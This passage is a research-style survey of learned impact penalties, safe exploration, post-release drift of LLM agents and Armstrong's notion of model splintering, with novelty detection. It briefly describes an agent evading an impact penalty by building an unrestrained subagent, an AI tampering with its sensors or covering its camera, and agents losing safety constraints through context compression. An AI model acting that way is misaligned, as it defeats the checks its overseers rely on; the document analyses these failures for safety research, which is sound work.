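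They offered arguments and intuitions for all these claims but ran no experiments, and they expected to be partly wrong. The SafeLife experiments support them in one respect, since AUP's agent went through its warm-up without the penalty. But the penalty then worked on new levels, so a sandbox warm-up can generalize, at least between levels from the same generator.

Readers who commented on the post mostly discussed a separate requirement, that a safeguard must still allow some high-impact actions. One commenter's question also bears on the warm-up: could the safeguard work like a prior belief that dominates at first and gives way as the agent learns? The reply in Schimpf and Fluri's discussion with readers was that starting out more restrictive seemed sensible, much as control engineers explore the region in which a system is stable without leaving it. Another commenter proposed that the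 agent ask a human supervisor before any high-impact step. A restriction that needs no learning could cover the period before the learned penalty is ready.

### Earlier versions and gradual release

Developers rarely release an agent all at once. They can deploy a weak version, collect data from its use, and train the next version on that data. After several rounds, much of what the agent has learned comes from the world.

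Schimpf and Fluri anticipated this objection and argued that some version must still make first contact without adequate preparation. If the earlier version could take the same actions as the new one, it faced the same danger when it was released. If it could take fewer actions, the new version is still unprepared for the additional ones.

This reply shows that every new ability has a first use, but not that every first use is equally dangerous. If each version can affect the world only slightly more than the last, its worst mistake will be only slightly worse. Gradual release protects less well when a small extension greatly increases the possible harm, as when an assistant that could only draft payments gains permission to send them. It also protects less well when a new version is much more capable, because it may combine familiar actions into plans no earlier version tried.

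Training and deployment can overlap, although the objection and the reply both treat them as separate phases. In the usual picture, four things change together at release: engineers stop updating the agent's parameters, its mistakes become more serious, it can reach the world, and it meets situations that the engineers did not choose. These changes can also happen at different times. Engineers may continue to update a deployed system, a robot can wreck itself while still in training, and a company can use a model internally before its training has finished. OpenAI did not keep WebGPT, a language model that answers questions by searching the web, in a sandbox during training.

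Training on real interactions makes the training distribution more like deployment, so a penalty is more likely to generalize. But the agent then makes its early mistakes in the world, before the penalty works. Distribution shift can also occur during training, as a more capable agent reaches situations it could not reach before. A penalty frozen early in training, like the one in SafeLife, may therefore be out of date before deployment.

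### Drift after release

Research from 2026 suggests that agents built from large language models can also move away from their training conditions as they run. Such an agent acts on its *context*, the text of its instructions, recent actions and notes, which changes throughout a long task. *Agent Drift* (2026) points out that behavior can degrade even when the model's parameters don't change. It infers that the cause lies in the context and in how the model samples its outputs, which methods used only during training may not address.

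*The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes how an agent on a long task could lose a safeguard when it compresses its context to make room. If the compression keeps only what the task requires, it may drop a safety constraint that has not yet come up, and the constraint may be gone by the time it matters. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slower version, in which repeated summaries strip detail from an agent's memory and change how strongly it records a preference. For example, "never delete these files" might become "prefers to keep files". Users may not notice such changes. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that a drifting system can seem increasingly useful and familiar to its user.

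Short tests can miss the problem. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested do extremely well on static, single-turn benchmarks, but that many agents drift under pressure from their context. In Vending-Bench, a test that *The Horizon Gap* reviews, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (pieces of words). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

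None of this work tests a learned impact penalty. A penalty trained into a model's parameters cannot be lost when the agent's context is summarized, although the agent may still drift into situations where the penalty is inaccurate. The Vending-Bench failures appeared in a simulation, which suggests that longer sandbox runs would expose some of them. *Inherited Goal Drift* recommends such runs before deployment. This matters most for gradual release, because a first month without problems is weaker evidence about the second if the agent's context has changed in the meantime.

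### Bounding failures while the agent learns

If no sandbox is sufficient, the agent has to finish learning in the world, and designers need to limit the harm it does meanwhile. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) derived a limit that applies at every policy update, not only at the end of training. Their method uses a safety critic like SQRL's but trains it to overestimate risk. Training raises the critic's risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for recorded actions, so that unfamiliar actions look dangerous.

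At each step, the agent samples up to 100 possible actions and looks for one with an estimated risk of at most $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_C)$. Here $\chi$ is the probability of failure per episode that the designer will tolerate, and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. The threshold tightens as the failure rate approaches $\chi$. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

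With probability at least $1-\omega$, the updated policy's chance of failing in an episode satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

The term $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the failure rate on a finite sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the added risk of an action. $\delta$ limits how far one update can change the policy, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk across all states from letting the new policy choose one action.

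The bound is useful only if the critic's overestimate offsets the fraction inside the brackets. If $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the fraction is about 0.027. Without an overestimate, it would add about 0.54 to the bound, which is very large for a probability of failure, but an average overestimate of 0.027 cancels it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues can guarantee only that $\epsilon_C$ is at most 2. With the same $\gamma$ and $\delta$, an $\epsilon_C$ of 2 would require an overestimate above 5, which is impossible because the critic's estimates cannot exceed 1. At these settings, the proof cannot guarantee a failure rate below $\chi$ in every case, and designers would need much smaller updates.

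The method requires a signal that reports each failure, a critic that errs towards caution, and small policy updates. It also assumes that a failure ends the episode and that the agent can start another. In the first round, the procedure sets $\hat V_C$ equal to $\chi$, so the threshold is zero and the agent accepts only actions rated as perfectly safe. This rule is cautious, but the ratings come from an untrained critic unless designers supply earlier data.

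Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated navigation and robotics tasks, where it reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Even with $\chi$ set to zero, there were quite a few early failures. They attributed these mainly to errors in the untrained critic, which the proof does not fully account for. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate dropped below the chosen threshold. They also proved that if $\chi$ shrinks at the right rate, the bound on total failures grows with the square root of experience, so four times the experience allows about twice the failures. This is acceptable for a robot that can fall over and get up again, but it does not help if the first failure is catastrophic. They acknowledge that an agent that learns about failure only from a failure signal has to fail a few times.

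### Limiting force instead of failures

A designer can also accept that the agent will make mistakes and limit how much damage each one does. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, applied this idea to a robot arm transferred from simulation to the real world. They noted that training in isolation can be misleading, since a robot meant to work with people would probably train in a room with no people in it.

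The designer first specifies a safety constraint, such as keeping a cup upright, and assumes that damage can occur only when the robot violates it. If $p_u$ is the fraction of time steps that violate the constraint, and the worst damage is proportional to the limit $T_{\lim}$ on the robot's torque (its turning force), expected damage stays under the cap $D_{\text{safe}}$ as long as

$$p_u\, T_{\lim} \le D_{\text{safe}}$$

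The robot starts with a torque limit below $D_{\text{safe}}$, so the condition holds even if every step is unsafe, and the robot doesn't have to learn anything about the new environment first. After each batch of attempts, it measures $p_u$ and adds two allowances, one for actions that a higher limit would newly permit and one for changes in the policy. Both allowances treat every such change as unsafe. The new limit is $D_{\text{safe}}$ divided by this pessimistic estimate.

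In one simulated test, Held and colleagues reduced the robot's masses and damping by factors of 10 to 100, a far larger change in dynamics than in the SQRL experiments. With $D_{\text{safe}} = 0.5$, the limit started at 0.1 newton-meters and could rise to 3. Expected damage stayed below the cap, but exceeded it when they removed either allowance. In tests with other caps, small batches sometimes led to violations. The method was also slow because the limit could rise by at most 5% per round. Going from 0.1 to 3 would take at least 70 rounds, or nearly an hour of movement.

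On a real PR2 robot, the method spilled an average of 7.8 almonds from a full cup in about eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. But the real joints had much more friction than the simulated ones, so Held and colleagues had to start the torque limit at 1.8, with a damage cap of 1.3. At that limit, a robot that violated the constraint at every step would have exceeded the cap, so the worst-case guarantee did not hold at the start. Expected damage stayed below the cap in all three training runs, which means the robot was unsafe less than 72% of the time at the initial limit.

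The method requires a known safety constraint and some quantity, such as torque or speed, that can be limited to reduce the damage from any mistake. An agent that deletes files has no obvious equivalent, since deleting a file slowly doesn't reduce the loss. A low limit could also distort a learned impact penalty. A robot that learned AUP's Q-functions at low torque might find that vases survive being pushed, so its penalty for pushing them would be too small once the limit rose.

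### Learning the penalty from people after deployment

When a side effect is tolerable for a while, an agent can learn about it from the people around it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as possible. Its designers overlooked the rug, so the robot dirties it. After deployment, the robot collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and plans again.

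The task has priority over the penalty. The designer sets a *slack*, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. If crossing the rug takes 10 steps and going around it takes 14, a slack of 4 is enough to keep the rug clean. A user who cares more about speed than a clean rug can set the slack lower.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in simulated box-pushing and driving tasks. Corrections, in which a person stops the agent and names an acceptable action, needed few samples but constant supervision. When a person approved or rejected randomly chosen actions, 500 answers reduced side effects considerably, although people may find it hard to judge actions in isolation. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about states the demonstrator never visited. The agent could also learn by exploring. Saisubramanian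 and colleagues ran this exploration in a simulator and recommended doing so wherever real exploration is risky, but this approach still depends on whether the sandbox resembles the world.

The approach covers only side effects that are not safety-critical, always follow from the same action in the same state, and appear immediately. The agent must also perceive the features that matter. A penalty learned from surface types can carry over from one rug to another, but when the researchers removed surface type from the robot's state, the robot became worse at avoiding the rug. States that looked identical to it then received conflicting feedback, because pushing the box was harmful in some and harmless in others.

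When an agent cannot learn to avoid a side effect, people can sometimes change its surroundings instead, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call *environment shaping*. A person looks at samples of the agent's planned behavior and makes small changes to the environment, such as removing the rug, while checking that the agent can still complete its task. This requires no learned penalty, but the person has to be able to foresee the harm by looking at those samples.

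All these methods for making an agent's early period in the world safer require someone to identify the harm, through a failure signal, a safety constraint or feedback. General impact penalties were meant to cover harms nobody had thought to identify. While the agent learns such a penalty, a designer could use a torque limit or a safety critic to guard against known dangers, but other side effects would go unpenalized until the warm-up ended.

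## Model splintering: when the features behind a penalty come apart

A learned penalty can fail even after a complete warm-up if the features it depends on stop occurring together. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described this problem in 2020 and called it *model splintering*.

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrate model splintering with the definition of death. People could once treat a stopped heart as death because it always came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Medicine then separated these features, so a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI that had learned the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues argue that every human concept outside mathematics is a label for a collection of correlated features,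 and that the label stops fitting when the features separate. "Damage", "fragile" and "side effect" are all such concepts.

### Models and refinements

Armstrong writes a *model* as $M = (F, E, Q)$. $F$ is a set of features, such as the pressure of a gas or the color of an object. $E$ is the set of environments in which the model is valid. For Newtonian mechanics, $E$ covers the speeds, energies and gravitational fields at which relativity and quantum effects make little difference. $Q$ is a probability distribution, where $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$ is the probability that the environment belongs to the subset $E_1$, given that it belongs to $E_2$. An agent might use $Q$ to infer how likely a blue object is to be fragile.

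This definition does not mention the true state of the world because Armstrong wanted to describe directly how designers and agents move from one imperfect model to another. An idealized agent that already assigned a probability to every possible world would treat the discovery of quantum physics as a routine update, and nothing in its calculations would show that its goal might need attention.

A *refinement* is a better model that covers at least the same ground. For $M^* = (F^*, E^*, Q^*)$ to refine $M$, there must be a map $q$ from some part $E^*_0$ of the new environments onto the old ones, so that every old environment has at least one counterpart in the new model. The map translates the new model's predictions into the old terms:

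$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

Here $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of new environments that $q$ sends into $E_1$. The new model is a refinement if $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$, judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

Armstrong's main example compares two models of gases. The ideal gas law, $PV = nR_gT$, relates pressure, volume, amount and temperature through a constant $R_g$ and treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation adds features that differ from gas to gas, such as the volume occupied by a mole of the molecules, and the map $q$ drops them. The two models make nearly the same predictions in everyday conditions but diverge when the gas is dense. For one mole in a one-liter tank at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives 24.6 atmospheres whatever the gas. With textbook constants, the van der Waals equation gives about 24.3 for nitrogen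 and 22.1 for carbon dioxide.

Armstrong also counts it as a refinement when an agent keeps the same features but meets a larger set of environments, as happens when it moves from training to testing.

### From refinement to splintering

An agent that refines its model has to rewrite its reward in terms of the new one. If $R$ is a reward on the old model, a *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward $R^*$ on the new model that satisfies

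$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0$$

A refactoring has to agree with the old reward wherever the old reward applied, but it can take any value elsewhere. The same definition covers penalties, since a penalty is a negative reward.

Suppose an agent loses one point for each atmosphere of pressure in a tank. Under the ideal gas law, the designer could instead have deducted one point for each unit of $nR_gT/V$, because the two quantities are always equal. In the new model they are only approximately equal, and only in everyday conditions. For the tank of carbon dioxide, the penalty based on pressure is 22.1 and the penalty based on $nR_gT/V$ is 24.6.

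Many refactorings are absurd, such as a penalty that follows the pressure in every tank except one particular new tank, which still agrees with all the old cases. Armstrong therefore considers only *natural refactorings*, which have a simple definition in the new features and agree with the old reward at least approximately. A refinement *splinters* a reward if the reward has no unique natural refactoring, usually because two natural refactorings disagree. A feature splinters if a reward for that feature alone would splinter, and a model splinters if any of its features does. For example, the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity splinters total rest mass.

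Adding features does not always cause splintering. If a robot learns to tell navy from sky blue, and objects of both shades are still fragile, every natural version of its penalty gives the same results as before.

### Blue things and fragile things

Suppose that in a sandbox an object is blue if and only if it is fragile. The agent incurs a penalty of 1 for hitting a blue, fragile object and no penalty for hitting any other. In deployment, color and fragility vary separately. Let $B$ equal 1 for a blue object and 0 otherwise, and let $G$ do the same for a fragile one. Every penalty of the form

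$$p = \alpha B + (1-\alpha)G$$

then fits the sandbox perfectly, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The table gives the penalty for hitting each kind of object in a deployment environment with 100 objects.

| Object | Number | "Do not hit blue things" ($\alpha = 1$) | "Do not hit fragile things" ($\alpha = 0$) | Twice blue minus fragile ($\alpha = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and fragile | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
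| Blue and sturdy | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fragile, not blue | 30 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two simple rules give different results for 40 objects. The color rule makes the agent steer around 10 sturdy objects needlessly and leaves 30 of the 70 fragile ones unprotected. The version with $\alpha = 2$ is worse, because it rewards the agent for hitting fragile objects that are not blue. Armstrong gives a similar case with a robot that sorts smooth red cubes from furry blue eggs. The robot can learn a rule that weights color in the wrong direction and still sort every training object correctly, because shape and texture outweigh the error.

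More training in the same sandbox cannot distinguish between these versions, since they all assign the same penalty to every object there. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a related result for the class of models it studies. If the observed attributes vary in only some directions, the data determine only the part of a concept that lies in those directions. In the sandbox, color and fragility vary only together, so the data show that their weights sum to 1 but don't determine each weight.

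Inspecting the agent may not help either. Armstrong pointed out that two observers can agree on every training case without sharing any features. If the agent tracks fragility and an engineer believes it tracks color, the engineer won't be able to discover the mistake through sandbox tests.

However, a deployed agent can notice the split before breaking anything, because it only has to see a green wine glass or a blue brick. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong explained this with images of one handwritten digit above another. In the labeled images, the two digits always match. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are really hundreds, because each curve of each digit could also be used to classify the image. Unlabeled images with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ.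 If the left and right halves of the digits varied independently instead, different features would matter. An agent can therefore learn from unlabeled data that its penalty has become ambiguous, and could treat this as a signal for caution, but it can't learn which version its designers wanted.

The wrong weight on color matters only once the correlation breaks, and missing information does not have the same effect. Suppose $\alpha = -1$, so the penalty counts fragility twice and subtracts color, and the agent can see that an object is blue but cannot tell whether it is fragile. As long as the correlation holds, the agent can use $Q$ to infer that the object is fragile and correctly predict a penalty of $2 - 1 = 1$.

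### Checking against the training environment directly

An agent that refines its model several times can miss splintering if it compares each model only with the one before. Suppose the agent in the example starts with only a color camera and learns the sandbox penalty "do not hit blue things". When it moves to the real room with the same camera, it keeps that rule because it has no natural alternative. Engineers later add a sensor that detects fragility. By then the agent is already applying its color rule in a room where color and fragility vary separately, so the natural choice is to keep it. Because each step had only one natural refactoring, the agent misses the splintering and leaves 30 fragile objects unprotected.

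The penalty does splinter when the sandbox is compared directly with the final model. Both features are now available, and the sandbox penalty could have been about either color or fragility, so it has two natural refactorings. A refactoring of a refactoring is always a refactoring of the original, but this example shows that the same is not true of natural refactorings. Armstrong concluded that when a reward comes from training, an agent should check for splintering relative to its model of the training environment, not its latest version of the reward.

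This matters for developers who release an agent gradually, because each release adds another step to the chain. They would have to keep a record of the original training environment that is detailed enough to check for features nobody measured at the time. In one of Armstrong's examples, the sorting robot discovers only after training that its cubes and eggs contain different metals. To detect splintering, it has to find out what the training objects contained and check whether each metal appeared in only one kind of object in training but not in the wider world.

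### "Side effect" and "power" under AUP

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, another co-author of the primer, apply the same diagnosis to AUP. Designers care about attainable utility, the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, because in typical situations it correlates with how much power the agent gains and how many side effects it causes. Armstrong and Gorman claim that this correlation fails in general situations, so AUP no longer restricts power or reduces side effects. In their view, the concepts of "power" and "side effect" have splintered, but they add that one could equally say the concepts are intact and only their correlation with attainable utility has failed.

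Describing AUP's problem as a broken correlation distinguishes it more clearly from the blue and fragile example, in which the learner may pick the wrong feature. AUP's designer has already picked the feature by choosing a mathematical formula that means the same thing everywhere, so an agent that learned its Q-functions perfectly would still have the problem.

Suppose a hospital robot's auxiliary rewards depend only on what its cameras see. If the robot deletes patient records that it never uses, its ability to earn those rewards does not change, so the deletion adds nothing to its penalty.

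Armstrong had earlier objected that an agent could get around impact measures by creating *subagents*, machines or programs that act for it. For example, an agent could build a second machine that pursues the agent's task without restraint but keeps the agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. If doing nothing is worth 10 on each goal, building the machine is also worth 10, so the penalty is zero even though the two machines together can do far more than the first could alone.

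Armstrong and Gorman do not say where typical situations end and report no experiment on the question. The subagent case requires an agent that can build a subagent and control its effects precisely, which a cleaning robot cannot do. Their claim is therefore a weak reason to distrust AUP in simple robots, but a stronger reason to distrust it in agents that can write and run other programs.

Armstrong also doubts that any measure can control side effects if it ignores what objects mean to people. In the conveyor-belt examples, the sushi and the vase are both intact now and will be gone if the agent does nothing, but people want the sushi eaten and the vase saved. He thinks an agent would have to learn this difference from examples, such as many environments in which people eat sushi and few in which vases break.

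### Effects the model cannot represent

An agent's model may also have no feature for the thing that its actions damage. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses this case in symbolic planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions using a model of facts that can change. Engineers have often written such a model by hand together with the goal, which forced them to think about the relevant part of the world. A program that learns its model from images or other raw data may lack a fact for some effect of its actions. Even a person who foresees that effect then has no direct way to tell the program to avoid it.

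Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the path of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner can limit the damage by minimizing the number of facts that change, as long as the model records which squares have oil on them. If the direct route contaminates six squares, a planner with the oil facts counts six changes that it could avoid by cleaning up. Without those facts, the clean and dirty routes look equally harmless, so the planner picks the shorter one. Klassen and colleagues note that they wrote the models in their earlier experiments by hand and included the relevant facts, so those results don't show how often learned models leave such facts out.

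In Armstrong's terms, the agent gets no warning while the oil is missing from its model, because there is no second version of the penalty to compare with the first. The penalty splinters when a refinement adds the oil to the model. "Minimize the number of facts that change" could then refer to only the facts in the old model or to all the facts in the new one, and both readings are natural.

Klassen and colleagues also suggest that a learned, general-purpose model with a large vocabulary may include facts about oil or vases that the person who set the goal never considered, which a planner could use to avoid side effects. They recommend that researchers put more effort into learning the effects of actions beyond those needed for a particular objective.

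Model splintering is a different problem from having the right features but the wrong dynamics, where a model rules out a side effect that can happen. The agent trained in the sandbox with reappearing vases had the wrong dynamics. It had a feature for broken vases but had learned that no vase stays broken.

### Whether splintering differs from distribution shift

Franklin and colleagues call model splintering a variation of "out-of-distribution" behavior, meaning failure under distribution shift. A commenter on Armstrong's account thought the link was much weaker. The commenter imagined a classifier that trains on pictures of black cats and white dogs and learns to sort them by color. It then fails on white cats and black dogs, although its features and probabilities have not changed. The commenter concluded that distribution shift happens to an agent from outside, while splintering occurs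 when a learning system revises its own model. On this view, splintering would be rare in most deep neural networks, because their parameters change but their set of features doesn't.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since insights about one problem may apply to the other. The commenter replied that engineers would prevent the two in different ways. They could address distribution shift by improving the agent's environment or helping the agent detect unfamiliar inputs, and splintering by designing the learning system so that dangerous revisions are less likely. The commenter agreed that once something had gone wrong, the remedies, such as switching off the agent, might be much the same. Armstrong was more interested in remedies the agent could apply itself.

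Armstrong's definitions are broader than the commenter's. Under them, a move to a larger set of environments is a refinement even when the features stay the same, so the classifier's concept of "cat" splinters into a color and a shape. In the AXRP interview, he placed all such changes on a continuum, from a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car, to a change in an agent's basic account of what exists.

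But the commenter's distinction identifies a risk that the continuum obscures. Suppose engineers retrain the encoder that supplies AUP's auxiliary reward, using the same SafeLife levels as before. The encoder's single output may now track something different, in which case the value network trained on the old output would no longer match it. A detector for unfamiliar levels would miss this because the environment has not changed.

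Whether the failure counts as distribution shift or model splintering can also depend on how someone describes the environment. If the only features are the agent's position and whether the vase is intact, the sandbox with reappearing vases differs from the real room only in its transitions, and the commenter would call the failure distribution shift. If "broken for good" is also a feature, two penalties fit the sandbox. One ignores all broken vases, and the other applies only to vases that are broken for good. The two give different results in the real room, so the penalty has splintered by Armstrong's definition.

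The commenter also suggested preventing splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, since those features survive any revision of the rest of the model. Franklin and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an AI that has to lower the concentration of carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. The AI might tamper with the sensors. "Sensor reading" would keep its meaning, but the readings would no longer measure the atmosphere. Similarly, an agent penalized whenever its camera shows a broken vase could cover the camera.

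Another commenter asked what separates splintering from *underspecification*, where one training procedure could return many predictors that perform about equally well. Many cases fit both descriptions. Franklin and colleagues mention a system that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in medical images but was detecting chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. One could also say that the sandbox underspecified the penalty for hitting blue, fragile objects.

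The idea of splintering is still useful because it covers changes in the features as well as in the data, and because it identifies the concept that failed. A designer who knows that color no longer predicts fragility knows which examples to collect next, which they couldn't work out just from knowing that several predictors fit the data equally well.

### How much rests on "natural"

Without the word "natural", almost any change to the world would splinter almost any reward. Suppose a robot earns a point for each red cube it counts, and someone adds another identical cube. "Count the red cubes" and "count the red cubes except the new one" give the same reward until the cube is added, then different rewards. Philosophers illustrate the same puzzle with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green until some date and blue after it. All past observations of green emeralds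 fit "grue" as well as "green".

In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Armstrong whether models splinter all the time. His example was the Bitcoin blockchain, which gets longer almost every day. Any concept could in principle reverse once the chain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that models splinter all the time, but said that the range of useful and acceptable extensions does not keep growing. He would ignore a sudden reversal unless something in a person's preferences or behavior pointed to it.

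Filan then observed that a new feature can be irrelevant, like the length of the blockchain, or extremely important, like whether people are still conscious. Armstrong replied that human judgment is very clear about which features matter. He is probably right about these two, but his reply implies that the formal definition does not supply the judgment, so an agent has to get it from people or learn it separately.

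Simplicity is not neutral either, because how simple a rule is depends on the features used to state it. Armstrong noted that a new feature could record either temperature or its distance from normal, and that the choice matters a great deal. If the feature is distance from normal, "keep it at zero" is a simple rule. If the feature is temperature, the same rule has to include a particular number, and "keep it low" may seem just as natural. *Concept Modulation Models* supports the general point with a theorem about when agreement on observed attributes extends to new ones. This requires structural assumptions that connect the new attributes to the old ones.

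The definition also needs a measure of degree. In another of Armstrong's examples, a world with a billion red cubes and a trillion blue eggs gains a single furry red cube. "Count the red things" includes the new cube and "count the smooth things" does not, which strictly speaking is enough to splinter the reward. Armstrong proposed replacing the yes-or-no test with a degree of splintering, but did not settle on a formula. Counting the objects that the two rewards treat differently would be a poor choice for a safety penalty, because the only such object might be a hospital's only ventilator.

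*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) proposes a measure of a related problem in vision models. It divides the data into $m$ regimes, finds the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a concept in one regime, and tests whether that direction works in another regime better than a random baseline. The *fragmentation score* is the share of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of regimes in which the test finds no significant transfer. A designer could run this test on the concept "fragile", using sandbox images and deployment images as the two regimes. However, a small sample can inflate the score, because the test may lack the data to detect transfer that exists.

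Armstrong makes modest claims for the mathematics. He recast his account in category theory, which studies objects through the maps between them, but wrote in *Generalised models as a category* that he was not fully convinced of its value as a tool. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* notes that he later dropped the set of environments $E$ from the definition because he considered it mostly superfluous, since an extended $Q$ can carry the same information. His slides at the Topos Institute list weaknesses including that the features fit poorly into the category theory and that transitions between models are not easy to understand. In the AXRP interview, he said that the formalism may be too general and that he did not know whether it was useful except as a thinking tool. He regards the difficulty of extending concepts to new models in real cases as mainly a question for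 experiments, because it is easy to invent toy examples that succeed and others that fail.

Even a reward with one clear natural refactoring may need an exception. A commenter described a factory where the manager keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave them there, but the natural extension of its reward is to sort them with the rest. The commenter thought that deferring to people could resolve this, but warned that an agent that tracks too few features won't recognize when the natural extension is inappropriate. A penalty for breaking fragile things raises the same problem with the glass over a fire alarm, which people should break in an emergency. The exception is easy to state if "emergency glass" is one of the agent's features. Without that feature, every natural version of the penalty protects the glass, so the agent has no reason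 to ask people about it.

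## Detecting novelty and acting cautiously

A penalty does not have to be right everywhere if the agent can notice where it may be wrong and hold back there. Benjamin Plaut, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for this approach using the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter. After deployment, it finds a vase on the counter. Its training data are equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so it cannot tell from the data which is true. Designers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything that might stand on a counter. Plaut concludes that designers should accept distribution shift as inevitable and build agents that detect it and act cautiously.

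Detection and caution can fail separately. An agent may recognize that a situation is unfamiliar and still do the wrong thing, or it may have a safe fallback but fail to detect the novelty that should trigger it.

### Signs that a penalty may be wrong

One common detector is an *ensemble*. The designer trains several copies of the network behind the penalty, each from a different random start. The copies tend to disagree more where they had less training data. If three copies estimate an action's penalty at 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, the agent can rely on those estimates. If they estimate it at 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4, the agent can use the highest value or ask someone.

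Copies of a learned penalty that were trained on the same misleading data can make the same mistake. In the sandbox where broken vases reappear, every copy of an AUP penalty would learn to assign a penalty of about 0.18 to breaking a vase, so the agent would detect no disagreement when it entered the real room.

A *density estimate* measures how probable an input is under the training data, and the agent treats improbable inputs as unfamiliar. This can go wrong when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose an input consists of 100 independent, normally distributed measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An input of all zeros almost never occurs, but it has the highest density, about $e^{50}$ times that of a typical training input. A broken sensor that reported only zeros would therefore look more familiar than any real reading. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and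 colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work arguing that even minimal errors in a density estimate can make detection fail.

Armstrong's account of splintering suggests detecting novelty from the penalty itself. When a penalty has several natural refactorings that conflict, the agent should be conservative or ask for feedback. In the earlier example with 100 objects, an agent that obeyed both the color rule and the fragility rule would avoid 80 of them, including every fragile one. If those are the only two candidate rules, asking one question about a green wine glass would show which is right.

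This signal is more selective than a general measure of novelty, because a new wall color that does not affect the penalty would not trigger it. Armstrong prefers it to methods that make an agent conservative in general, because he finds those methods hard to calibrate and is unsure how conservative they are. He also regards detection as a matter of degree.

All these detectors can miss novelty that the agent's features cannot represent. If the robot truck described earlier has no feature for oil, the oil doesn't make an ensemble's predictions diverge, the density of the truck's inputs looks normal, and its penalty has only one natural version. The agent may still get a clue when its predictions fail, for example when its wheels slip on the oil, but by then the oil has already leaked. A commenter on Armstrong's account compared the surprise of a failed prediction to a person feeling confused,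 and conflicting refactorings to a person feeling torn.

Detectors can also miss a change that the agent perceives. In 2024, Trinh, Plaut and colleagues tested novelty detectors on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so the agent couldn't tell whether its goal was the coin or the wall. When the coin moved, sophisticated detectors failed to identify the shift. A simple rule of asking for help after working on a level for a while without solving it did better. That rule relies on a confused agent getting stuck, so it would do little against side effects such as breaking a vase, which usually don't slow an agent down.

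### When an agent can learn to detect novelty

Fang and colleagues studied when detection is possible at all. In their setting, the learner sees only familiar inputs during training. At test time, a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs comes from a different, unknown distribution. The error of a detector $h$ is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on novel ones. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions the designer considers possible.

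If familiar and novel inputs can look the same, detection is generally not learnable. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of deployment inputs are novel, and 10% of familiar inputs are indistinguishable from 50% of novel ones. Calling all of these ambiguous inputs familiar adds $0.5\alpha$ to the error, and calling them all novel adds $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Calling them familiar is better only when $\alpha$ is below $1/6$, but the training data contain no information about $\alpha$.

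Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks, even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large for training to cover.

Novelty is easier to detect when novel inputs lie at least some distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones, as when an agent trained on handwritten digits sees photographs of landscapes. Under suitable conditions, a detector can then work by measuring the distance to the nearest training examples. Novel inputs that closely resemble familiar ones may remain undetectable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random novel one.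 It again concludes that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

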